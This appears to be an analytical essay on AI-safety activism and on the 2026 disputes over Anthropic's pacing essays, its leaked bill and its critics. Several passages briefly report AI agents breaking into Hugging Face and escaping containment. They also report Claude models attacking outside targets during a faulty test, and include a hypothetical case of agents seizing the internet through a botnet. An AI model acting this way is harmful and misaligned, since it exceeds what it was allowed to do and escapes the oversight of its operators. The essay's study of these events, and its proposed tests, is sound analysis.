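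Later that year The Midas Project told potential donors that Cognition had responded by releasing an acceptable use policy. Johnston thought his campaign had not yet been strong enough. He had asked how the company would test its product, but an acceptable use policy mainly tells customers what they may not do with it. The current version, Cognition's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), sets rules for users and warns that the company may monitor them. AI Agent Index's *Devin* lists Cognition's safety policies as "Unknown". This entry in an MIT catalogue dates from when the agent could run on OpenAI's o1 model. In December 2025, eighteen months after the campaign began, Cognition was not among the twelve companies that METR listed as having frontier safety policies.

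Magic, another startup that builds AI for programmers, was on the list. METR had noted earlier that Magic promised not to deploy its most advanced coding models without testing them for dangerous abilities and adding safeguards. So a small coding company could make the kind of promise Johnston wanted from Cognition. But Johnston did not include Magic's policy among his group's results for 2024, so the policy is poor evidence that campaigning works.

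The Cognition campaign was too small to be a fair test of the method. In its first months, the Midas Project had less than $25,000, one full-time employee and some volunteers. Its online platform for activists had around 60 users. Some institutional funders found the work too adversarial and worried about legal trouble and their own reputations. Johnston thought companies would ignore a campaign until it reached a critical mass. That is plausible, but a campaigner can use it to excuse almost any failure, so it helps that he also said he would consider closing the group or changing its strategy if he saw no clear impact.

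Even if Cognition had agreed, it could have rewritten its policy later. Johnston had argued that companies find voluntary promises hard to drop because they would look hypocritical, might face claims that they had misled customers or investors, and would have to dismantle teams and procedures. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause despite the bad publicity. Its filters against biological weapons better support his point about procedures, since many teams had already built them into their products.

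The Midas Project, which now calls itself a watchdog, gradually took on larger targets. When the promises made in Seoul came due in February 2025, Johnston graded the companies' policies and found them much worse than he had hoped, differing mostly in "how vague they can be while claiming to manage risks". He also set up an online form for writing to the attorneys general of California and Delaware about OpenAI's restructuring. He didn't expect them to block it, but thought close scrutiny might improve the terms, which is roughly what happened.

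### Sit-ins, hunger strikes and a march

Other activists wanted to disrupt the companies directly. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (Remmelt, 2024) announced that the group Stop AI would hold a sit-in at OpenAI's entrance gate at noon on 21 October. The group's press release claimed that a small number of people could easily stop the development of AGI by repeatedly blocking offices and data centres. Remmelt, one of the organisers, was more modest and thought they could be a persistent nuisance to OpenAI. He stressed that the sit-in would be peaceful and that the group refused to work with anyone who had other plans. Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum voted the post down to a score of minus 13.

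In September 2025 activists went on hunger strike outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Guido Reichstadter, who fasted outside Anthropic, warned that the companies' race was bringing everyone to "a point of no return", according to Futurism. Michaël Trazzi, who fasted for a week outside DeepMind's London offices, told Transformer that a short PauseAI protest had frustrated him because companies could easily ignore it. He said that pressing a company meant coming every day and "actually being annoying".

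Trazzi had some reason to hope that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, might listen. Alexander had quoted Hassabis as saying that, close to superintelligence, the best thing might be to pause and analyse the systems "down to minute detail", though this left Hassabis to decide when DeepMind was close enough to pause.

A week-long hunger strike is much stronger evidence of conviction than a signature on an open letter, and it may make an engineer who walks past every morning think harder about the work. By the former Humane League campaigner's reasoning, though, the strike mostly hurts the protester. The company loses money only if the strike persuades employees to leave, customers to complain or officials to act.

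On a Saturday in March 2026, Trazzi organised a protest called Stop the AI Race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. Elmore and Nate Soares spoke. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* put the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly white men. Elmore had once suggested that such protests are small because people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

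The protesters asked chief executives to promise a *conditional pause*, under which each company would stop developing more capable AI if the others did too. This avoids the main problem with the 2023 pause letter, because no company has to stop alone. But the promise can be almost worthless if it doesn't specify who "the others" are. An executive who believes that Chinese companies will never stop can make the promise and be praised for it without expecting to have to pause. A stricter promise might read: "We will halt training runs above an agreed size within 30 days of four named companies publishing the same promise, once an agreed inspector has access to all five." Anyone could then see who had made the promise and whether its conditions had been met.

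Elmore acknowledged that a pause also has a technical drawback. If companies are barred from using more computing power but keep finding better ways to use what they have, the first large training run after the pause could produce a sudden jump in AI ability. She thought the extra time for safety research was worth this risk, and mentioned a proposal to let computing power rise in controlled steps.

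Four months after the protest, Dario Amodei signed the employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Johnston told Fortune (2026) that such agreement among bitter rivals was "striking". The letter supports building tools to slow AI development, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to stop if the other companies do. The protesters can't claim that Amodei signed in response to them, because employees organised the letter and Anthropic had publicly called for a coordinated pause mechanism in early June.

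### Whether radical groups help moderate ones

The *radical flank effect* is the influence of a movement's more extreme members on its moderates. Protesters who block a road may make a moderate charity look reasonable by comparison, or make the whole cause look unreasonable. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told *Transformer* that both happen, and that violence in particular can damage the whole movement's reputation.

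Her group's example was Insulate Britain, whose unpopular roadblocks seemed to help more moderate campaigners for home insulation. One case can't prove that radical protest helps moderates, especially as rising fuel bills would have drawn attention to insulation anyway. A writer who had studied several earlier movements also thought that radical tactics tend to increase support for moderates. He cited campaigns that had disrupted the supply of lethal injection drugs and brought Starbucks into Fair Trade certification. Those campaigns show that pressure on companies can work, but they are weaker evidence on whether a protest outside Anthropic makes its staff more willing to listen to METR.

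The commenter who disagreed with Elmore suggested an experiment in which researchers would describe an AI protest to volunteers, making it confrontational for some and considerate for others, and then compare their attitudes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support from 50% to 53%, they would need about 4,400 people in each group. They could feasibly recruit that many from the general public, but not from the employees of one company, whose opinions may matter more. The two groups would total about 8,800 people, while Anthropic had about 5,400 employees, according to the estimate used in the count of the employees' letter.

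Another weakness of the comparison with the climate movement is that people who protest about AI have different goals. Rogers thinks climate groups can use very different tactics because they all want to limit warming. AI protesters include Hollywood writers protecting their jobs, neighbours of planned data centres and researchers who fear extinction. If a noisy group wins attention for data centres' water use, that may do nothing for an advocate of better safety tests. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI, feared that an alliance with anti-AI groups would bring in passionate people who badly misunderstood the situation. Anton Leicht, who had criticised the vagueness of the pacing proposals, worried that reasonable organisations would suffer by association with "perceived crackpot protesters".

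Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argued that keeping these people out would be a mistake. He said Congress will write AI laws for whoever turns up in an organised way, and far more people will turn up about jobs, surveillance and children than about superintelligence. He seems right about the numbers, but that doesn't show that a larger crowd would demand anything that reduced the risk of a catastrophe.

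### Threats and violence

Late in 2025, OpenAI's San Francisco offices went into lockdown over a threat purportedly made by an activist who was said to be a senior member of Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence.

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. He was reportedly carrying a manifesto that listed the names and home addresses of other AI executives, and he had written online about the risk that AI would cause human extinction. Within 48 hours police also arrested two people over a shooting at the house, but released them while the investigation continued. The two reportedly had no connection with the 20-year-old.

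The man had posted in PauseAI's public chatroom on Discord. The group said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Many people outside the field were less troubled, and some cheered the attack on Reddit and Instagram, several under their full names.

Nearly all the campaigners had ruled out violence well before the attack. PauseAI does not allow its members to break the law, even peacefully. Stop AI accepts civil disobedience, such as blocking an entrance, but not violence. The objections to violence are practical as well as moral. Alexander warned in 2022 that it was the quickest way to lose all public support. It would also be very unlikely to stop AI development, since a company can replace its chief executive and its rivals would keep working in the meantime.

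The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, a little over two weeks after hiring him, because clips had surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut down AI development.

Opponents can fairly ask whether warnings of extinction encourage attacks even when the people giving them condemn violence. Transformer answered that decades of dire climate warnings had not led to a similar rise in attacks on oil executives, and that political organising gives angry people something better to do. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because few climate campaigners say that one company's next product might kill everybody, and a person who believes this may feel there is no time to wait for an election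 or a law. Advocates who think the danger is real can hardly stop describing it, but they can avoid language that treats executives as targets, give frightened people lawful work to do, and report threats to the police.

They have much less control over who joins in. PauseAI wants a broad movement, so it runs a chatroom that strangers can enter. The man arrested in April had reportedly posted 34 messages there over about two years.

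## Anthropic and its critics in autumn 2026

Anthropic already knew several of the people who criticised it most sharply in autumn 2026. Jacob Coxon, one of its own researchers, was the first to make news. He resigned in early September and posted on X about the dangers of AI. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* reported that Anthropic researchers had warned that the technology could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Over the next three months, the press obtained a bill the company had drafted, a campaigner listed its contradictions, and Nobel laureates signed a statement against it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered some of this at length and published two essays about slowing AI down.

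### Amodei's case for slowing down

The first essay, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), appeared on 12 September, days after Coxon resigned. In it, he named two developments that had convinced him. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also acknowledged that milder incidents had happened at Anthropic.

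Amodei wanted companies to keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and he wanted outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He said a pause had made little sense to him in 2023 because the models of that time could hardly deceive anyone or carry out an attack. Studying those dangers in them would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models about what can go wrong, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

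This answers only part of the 2023 pause letter. The letter also called for time to write shared safety rules and arrange outside audits, and work on both could have started without a more dangerous model. Amodei was still asking for such rules and audits in September 2026.

He proposed that Anthropic admit embedded evaluators immediately, that companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported him. Trump refused, and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI.

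Alberto expected people to take Amodei's worries seriously partly because Coxon had already made fears about safety mainstream. Coxon may therefore have made people more receptive to Amodei, but there is much less reason to think Coxon changed Amodei's mind, since Amodei had already signed the employees' letter in July.

### The leaked bill

In October, Politico reported that Anthropic was quietly pitching an AI safety bill to lawmakers. The company had turned a policy framework from June into draft legislation and shared it with a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collected the first reactions, most of them hostile.

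Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a compromise bill from the summer. The draft had stronger transparency rules but weaker enforcement. It also went further in overriding state laws (*preemption*). One critic thought it would replace almost all of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, objected most to two provisions. The first appeared to stop states from suspending a model to protect their residents from an imminent catastrophe, leaving that power to the federal government alone. The second would make the power very hard to use, because officials would have to show an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, and explain in detail why nothing short of a block would prevent it. The court would not defer to their judgement, and it would be required to consider the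 harm to the developer but nothing on the other side. Calvin concluded that the bill would protect people less than existing law. Nate Soares of MIRI similarly said the bill would make it harder for a court to restrict an AI that threatened all humanity.

The lawyer Charlie Bullock was kinder. He called the draft "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill" and gave Anthropic credit for proposing one at all. It improved on the FRONTIER Act by keeping auditors on continuously and giving them better access to information. He also saw a respectable reason for weak emergency powers, since a president who disliked an AI company could abuse strong ones. Anthropic had grounds for this fear because the Trump administration had ordered two of its models suspended. But Bullock thought it was a bad mistake not to require auditors to hold a government licence. He expected unlicensed auditors to compete for customers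 by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, held Anthropic to a position it had taken in June. The company had written that Congress should not override state law unless the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework. Bores considered the federal bill weaker than the framework, and in places weaker than existing state law, so by that standard it should not have overridden state law.

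Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied over the same weekend. Mowshowitz reproduces his answer in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the company would revise the language on state law to clarify that states could still set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He accepted that the bar for blocking a model must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power, but he defended a "meaningful standard" as a guard against abuse. He thought it was probably time to revisit the thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion, which came from California law. He also pointed out that the draft let a court halt a developer's internal use of a dangerous model, which Mowshowitz agreed was a big improvement.

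Mowshowitz still disagreed about emergencies. Cimino had compared blocking a model to urgent action on dangerous workplaces and chemicals. Mowshowitz answered that under workplace safety law officials can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer, and that a mistake with advanced AI may be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to be able to block a model first and defend the decision in court soon afterwards. The prompt court review would protect a company from a long abusive order but not from a short one. Which design is better depends on how many wrongful suspensions people would accept to prevent one catastrophe. Cimino's answer did not cover this trade-off.

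Mowshowitz also complained that an incident like the one at Hugging Face would not have triggered any of the thresholds. He was probably only half right. According to Cimino, the draft required developers to report a model that broke out of containment and reached outside systems, so OpenAI would have had to report the break-in. But a court would have found it much harder to stop the model, because nobody had died and the damage was far below $1 billion.

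### Calvin's list and Amodei's reply

Calvin was not satisfied with the company's response and moved from discussing the bill to criticizing Anthropic as a whole. He listed nine actions, most of them recent, that he thought contradicted the company's warnings. Amodei replied to him on X, and Mowshowitz reproduced both the list and the reply. The table groups Calvin's examples by Amodei's answer.

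| Amodei's answer | Actions on Calvin's list |
|---|---|
| Ordinary business that predated his call for pacing | A team designing the company's own chips; deals for $500 billion of computing power; Claude "leading" 26% of AI development tasks; heavy use of computing power to speed up AI research |
| Necessary flexibility | Dropping the promise to pause alone; writing a second, weaker safety framework with no binding rules on internal use |
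| Could have been handled better | A letter to Congress that played down break-ins by Claude; a remark that "you can't do safety from second place"; the draft bill |

Amodei thanked Calvin, called himself a fan of his investigative work, and said something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not get "harshly criticized basically every day". He took responsibility for some mistakes. He also thought that most of what Calvin disliked followed from a strategy Anthropic had pursued for years, and he offered his own list of things that had cost the company money and made AI safer:

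- it had supported SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular, and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed
- it had put strict biological safeguards on its models
- it had delayed its Mythos model
- it had refused to drop limits on military use of Claude
- it had supported export controls on chips and declined to sell to companies based in China
- it had published long reports on its models and an essay on AI policy
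- it had given 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund

Several of these decisions went against Anthropic's commercial interests. Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge* reported in February that officials were threatening a $200 million military contract because Anthropic did not want Claude used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Amodei estimated that by holding Mythos back from February to June, the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post hostile to the company. Other decisions are weaker evidence, because export controls hamper Anthropic's Chinese competitors as well as making AI safer, and long reports cost little compared with a model launch. Amodei anticipated this objection and said that anyone could suggest an ulterior motive for each decision. Mowshowitz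 did not suspect a scheme behind any of them, but thought that in several cases other considerations had forced the company to act as it did.

Neither list offsets the other, because Calvin asked whether Anthropic's conduct matched its warnings, and a company can make expensive sacrifices while also doing things it says are dangerous. Amodei had to explain why the dangerous things were worth doing, and his explanation was what he calls the "race to the top". Anthropic hopes to make its competitors more careful by showing that a leading company can be careful and still succeed.

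Amodei (2026) later wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this method works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead makes the whole field move faster. He adds in a footnote that the method still works to some extent for a company that is behind. This last point makes it hard to defend Anthropic's remark about second place, which he had already listed among the things the company could have handled better.

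Embedded evaluators are the best recent example in Amodei's favour, since OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment soon after he made it, though OpenAI also had the Hugging Face attack to answer for. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz also suspected that job candidates praise Anthropic's practices partly to fit in. His larger objection was that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better safety practices, which is a bad trade if even the best practices are inadequate.

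### Evidence that could settle three of the disputes

Amodei defends Anthropic's computing budget by saying that it predates his call for pacing. This is a good answer to a charge of hypocrisy made in October, but it will get weaker with time, because a company can change how it uses its computers. To settle the matter, outsiders would need to know how much computing power Anthropic used to make models more capable before September and some months later, both in total and as a percentage of all its computing power. If the share fell from 60% to 50% while the company's total computing power doubled, the amount used for capabilities would still have risen by two thirds.

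After reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story. METR's researchers attributed much of the speedup to help from AI. The estimate supports Calvin's view that the company was accelerating, but it compares whole years, so it can't show whether anything changed after the September essay.

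Anyone can check Calvin's claim that the second framework contains no binding rules on a model's internal use by comparing it with the Responsible Scaling Policy. It is harder to judge whether Anthropic needed the flexibility. Amodei could settle much of that question by describing a decision in which a binding rule would have forced the company to do something less safe. Having two documents doesn't prove bad faith, since any company's lawyers would want to separate its ambitions from the promises a regulator can enforce. But Mowshowitz worried that it showed Anthropic would write one version for the law and another for real. He made a similar complaint in April about the company's dropped promise to pause, arguing that people had relied on it and that breaking it made later agreements harder for companies and governments to trust. If he is right, Anthropic will find it harder to get its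 rivals to agree on a slower pace, as it now wants them to.

Investigators could test the claims in the letter to Congress more directly. Anthropic wrote that the incidents in which Claude had attacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", but later walked this back. Investigators could run the same models in the same faulty test environment, then repeat the test with clear signs that the targets were real and off limits. The faulty setup would explain most of what happened if the models stopped, but not if they noticed the signs and carried on. Full transcripts of the original incidents would also show whether the models had recognised where they were.

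### A statement on the eve of the share sale

The Center for AI Safety, whose one-sentence statement about extinction Amodei had signed in 2023, published "MisAnthropic" on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq. "MisAnthropic" accused the company of warning that self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape human control while racing to build it first. It also accused Anthropic of weakening its own safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suited it. It concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urged readers to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

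At least 80 researchers, executives and academics had signed the statement, according to The National. They included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. At least one signatory, Igor Babuschkin, had co-founded a competitor, xAI. Mint noted that some signatories wanted slower AI development and others wanted it faster. This made them hard to dismiss as one faction with a familiar complaint. It may also explain why the statement proposed no remedy, since people who disagreed about the speed of AI development could more easily agree that Anthropic was inconsistent.

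Anthropic hardly disputes the facts behind the main charge. Before the sale, it told investors in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. In September, Claude reportedly accounted for more than 90% of the company's code contributions, and Amodei wrote that AI was starting to improve itself at Anthropic. Tegmark said that Anthropic's leaders warned of extinction in public but were "pedal to the metal" in private, although the filing and Amodei's statement were already public. Anthropic and its critics mainly disagree about whether a company that fears a technology can make it safer by being among the first to build it.

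The charge about lobbying does depend on disputed facts. The Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York, while Amodei says the company asked for a stronger SB 53 than California passed. Both accounts could be true if they refer to different bills or to different drafts of the same bill. Anthropic's letters to legislators and its proposed amendments would show which clauses it tried to strengthen or cut.

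"Not a safe AI company" can mean that Anthropic is less safe than its rivals or that it is less safe than the danger requires. The Future of Life Institute's July index is evidence against the first reading, since it ranked Anthropic first, but it fits the second well, since Anthropic's top grade was a C+. Mowshowitz had made this distinction three weeks earlier, writing that a company could be the best of the alternatives and still not good enough.

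The National reported that Anthropic did not immediately respond. The company may have thought an answer would only draw attention to the statement. Its lawyers may also have advised silence, because securities law restricts what a company can say in public while it is selling shares. The signatories did not ask for anything specific that Anthropic could grant. Tegmark instead urged investors to think twice before risking "the lives of their loved ones".

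Investors still bought shares in the sale, which raised $81.3 billion, the most on record, and valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. The statement came too late to fairly test whether safety arguments can sway investors. A company normally takes orders over the preceding days or weeks and sets the price before trading begins, so most buyers had probably already decided.

### Two essays on 30 November

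In his second essay on pacing, Amodei proposed that a federal law include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a power to hold back models whose safeguards have not kept up. On several points he was now closer to critics of the leaked bill.

| Subject | Leaked draft, October | Amodei's essay, November |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | Overrides state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | Federal law should be mainly a floor, and states should be free to go further in most areas |
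| Outside testers | Auditors need no government licence | Government agencies, or organisations they license, do the testing |
| Stopping a model | A court may block it if officials prove an imminent catastrophe and rule out alternatives | Government may block training or release when capabilities outrun safeguards |
| Self-improvement | Cimino said policies on the pace of development would follow later | Developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successors |

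The critics probably deserve some credit for the first of these changes, because Cimino had promised in October to revise the language on state law, citing their objections. The evidence that they influenced the other changes is weaker. Cimino had said some ideas from the September essay were too new to include in the draft, so Anthropic may have planned to add them anyway. The Democrats' victories in early November had also made stronger legislation more likely, which gave the company less reason to offer a compromise. A revised bill would be better evidence than an essay, since the critics' main complaints were about how particular clauses would work in court.

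In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next model by at least six weeks. The company moved pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January so it could first improve security and alignment, and said it would wait longer if progress by then was unsatisfactory.

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) lists what Anthropic was doing in the meantime. Dozens of capabilities engineers had moved to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were following. The company was training sensitive models on isolated computers to make theft harder, and it had dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for some of the delay.

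Anthropic appears to have decided on the delay before the statement of 18 November. Tech Trenches points out that in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, the company told investors that it had "recently" put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect it better against theft. If this was the same delay, the MisAnthropic signatories can't have caused it. Calvin and the bill's critics were active before the filing, but nothing connects them to the decision either. Amodei's stated reasons match what he had been writing since September.

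Tech Trenches makes a more serious objection, that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day training starts. The writer believes some delay occurred, because a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal trouble, but notes that the company chose both dates and will decide when it has done enough. METR's staff could reduce this problem if Anthropic lets them confirm and report the dates. Meanwhile, Anthropic had released new versions of its commercial models on 9 November, ten days before the shares began trading.

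Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic now makes progress twice as fast as a year ago, as METR's estimate suggests, then even if all work stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring as much progress as 92 weeks used to. The company would lose ground to a rival that kept going, but society would still have less time to prepare than it had a year earlier.

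Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) ("Claude's owner delays training of the next generation of AI") reports that Anthropic also began an experiment in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it in research to make its successors more capable. Safety work is exempt, and Anthropic decides what qualifies. Amodei wants the law to require a wait at least four times as long. This is not hypocritical, because a legal limit would also apply to his competitors, whereas a voluntary one slows down only Anthropic.

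Altman and Greg Brockman published their own essay hours later, calling for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", as quoted in the Business Times. They argued that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Amodei wants to control how quickly AI improves and believes that careful development can make the risks very small. Altman and Brockman went further in one respect, suggesting that at some level of ability, care might not be enough. But their limit would be much harder to enforce than Amodei's waiting period, which an inspector could verify by checking dates. Regulators would first have to agree on what "relative to people" means, since a model may be far better than people at mathematics and worse at running a shop.

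### What the critics got from Anthropic

| Method | What came from Anthropic | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon's resignation | An essay on slowing down, days later | Weak: Amodei gave other reasons and had held similar views for months |
| Criticism of the leaked bill | A four-point defence and promised changes | Fairly strong on state law: Cimino named the criticisms he was answering |
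| Calvin's list | Thanks, admitted mistakes and a defence of the strategy | Strong for the reply itself, but Amodei announced no change because of it |
| The MisAnthropic statement | No immediate reply | None for the delayed training run, which Anthropic seems to have disclosed earlier |

People who had read the bill could point to particular clauses, and Anthropic could rewrite a clause without slowing its business. Calvin asked for more than that, and Amodei gave him reasons instead. Those reasons were still useful to other critics, because Amodei had said which examples were mistakes and which were deliberate choices, and he could not easily change that account later. In the November essay he linked to his reply as evidence of the company's sacrifices.

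Amodei also wrote in November that stopping AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits were great, and that it could be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz asked him to separate these reasons by saying whether he would want a pause if every relevant country and company joined it. If he would, his objection is mainly about enforcement, which inspectors and treaties could in principle address; otherwise, the case for continuing depends much more on his confidence that AI can be built safely. Mowshowitz found no explanation in the essay of where that confidence came from or how Anthropic would find out if it was misplaced.
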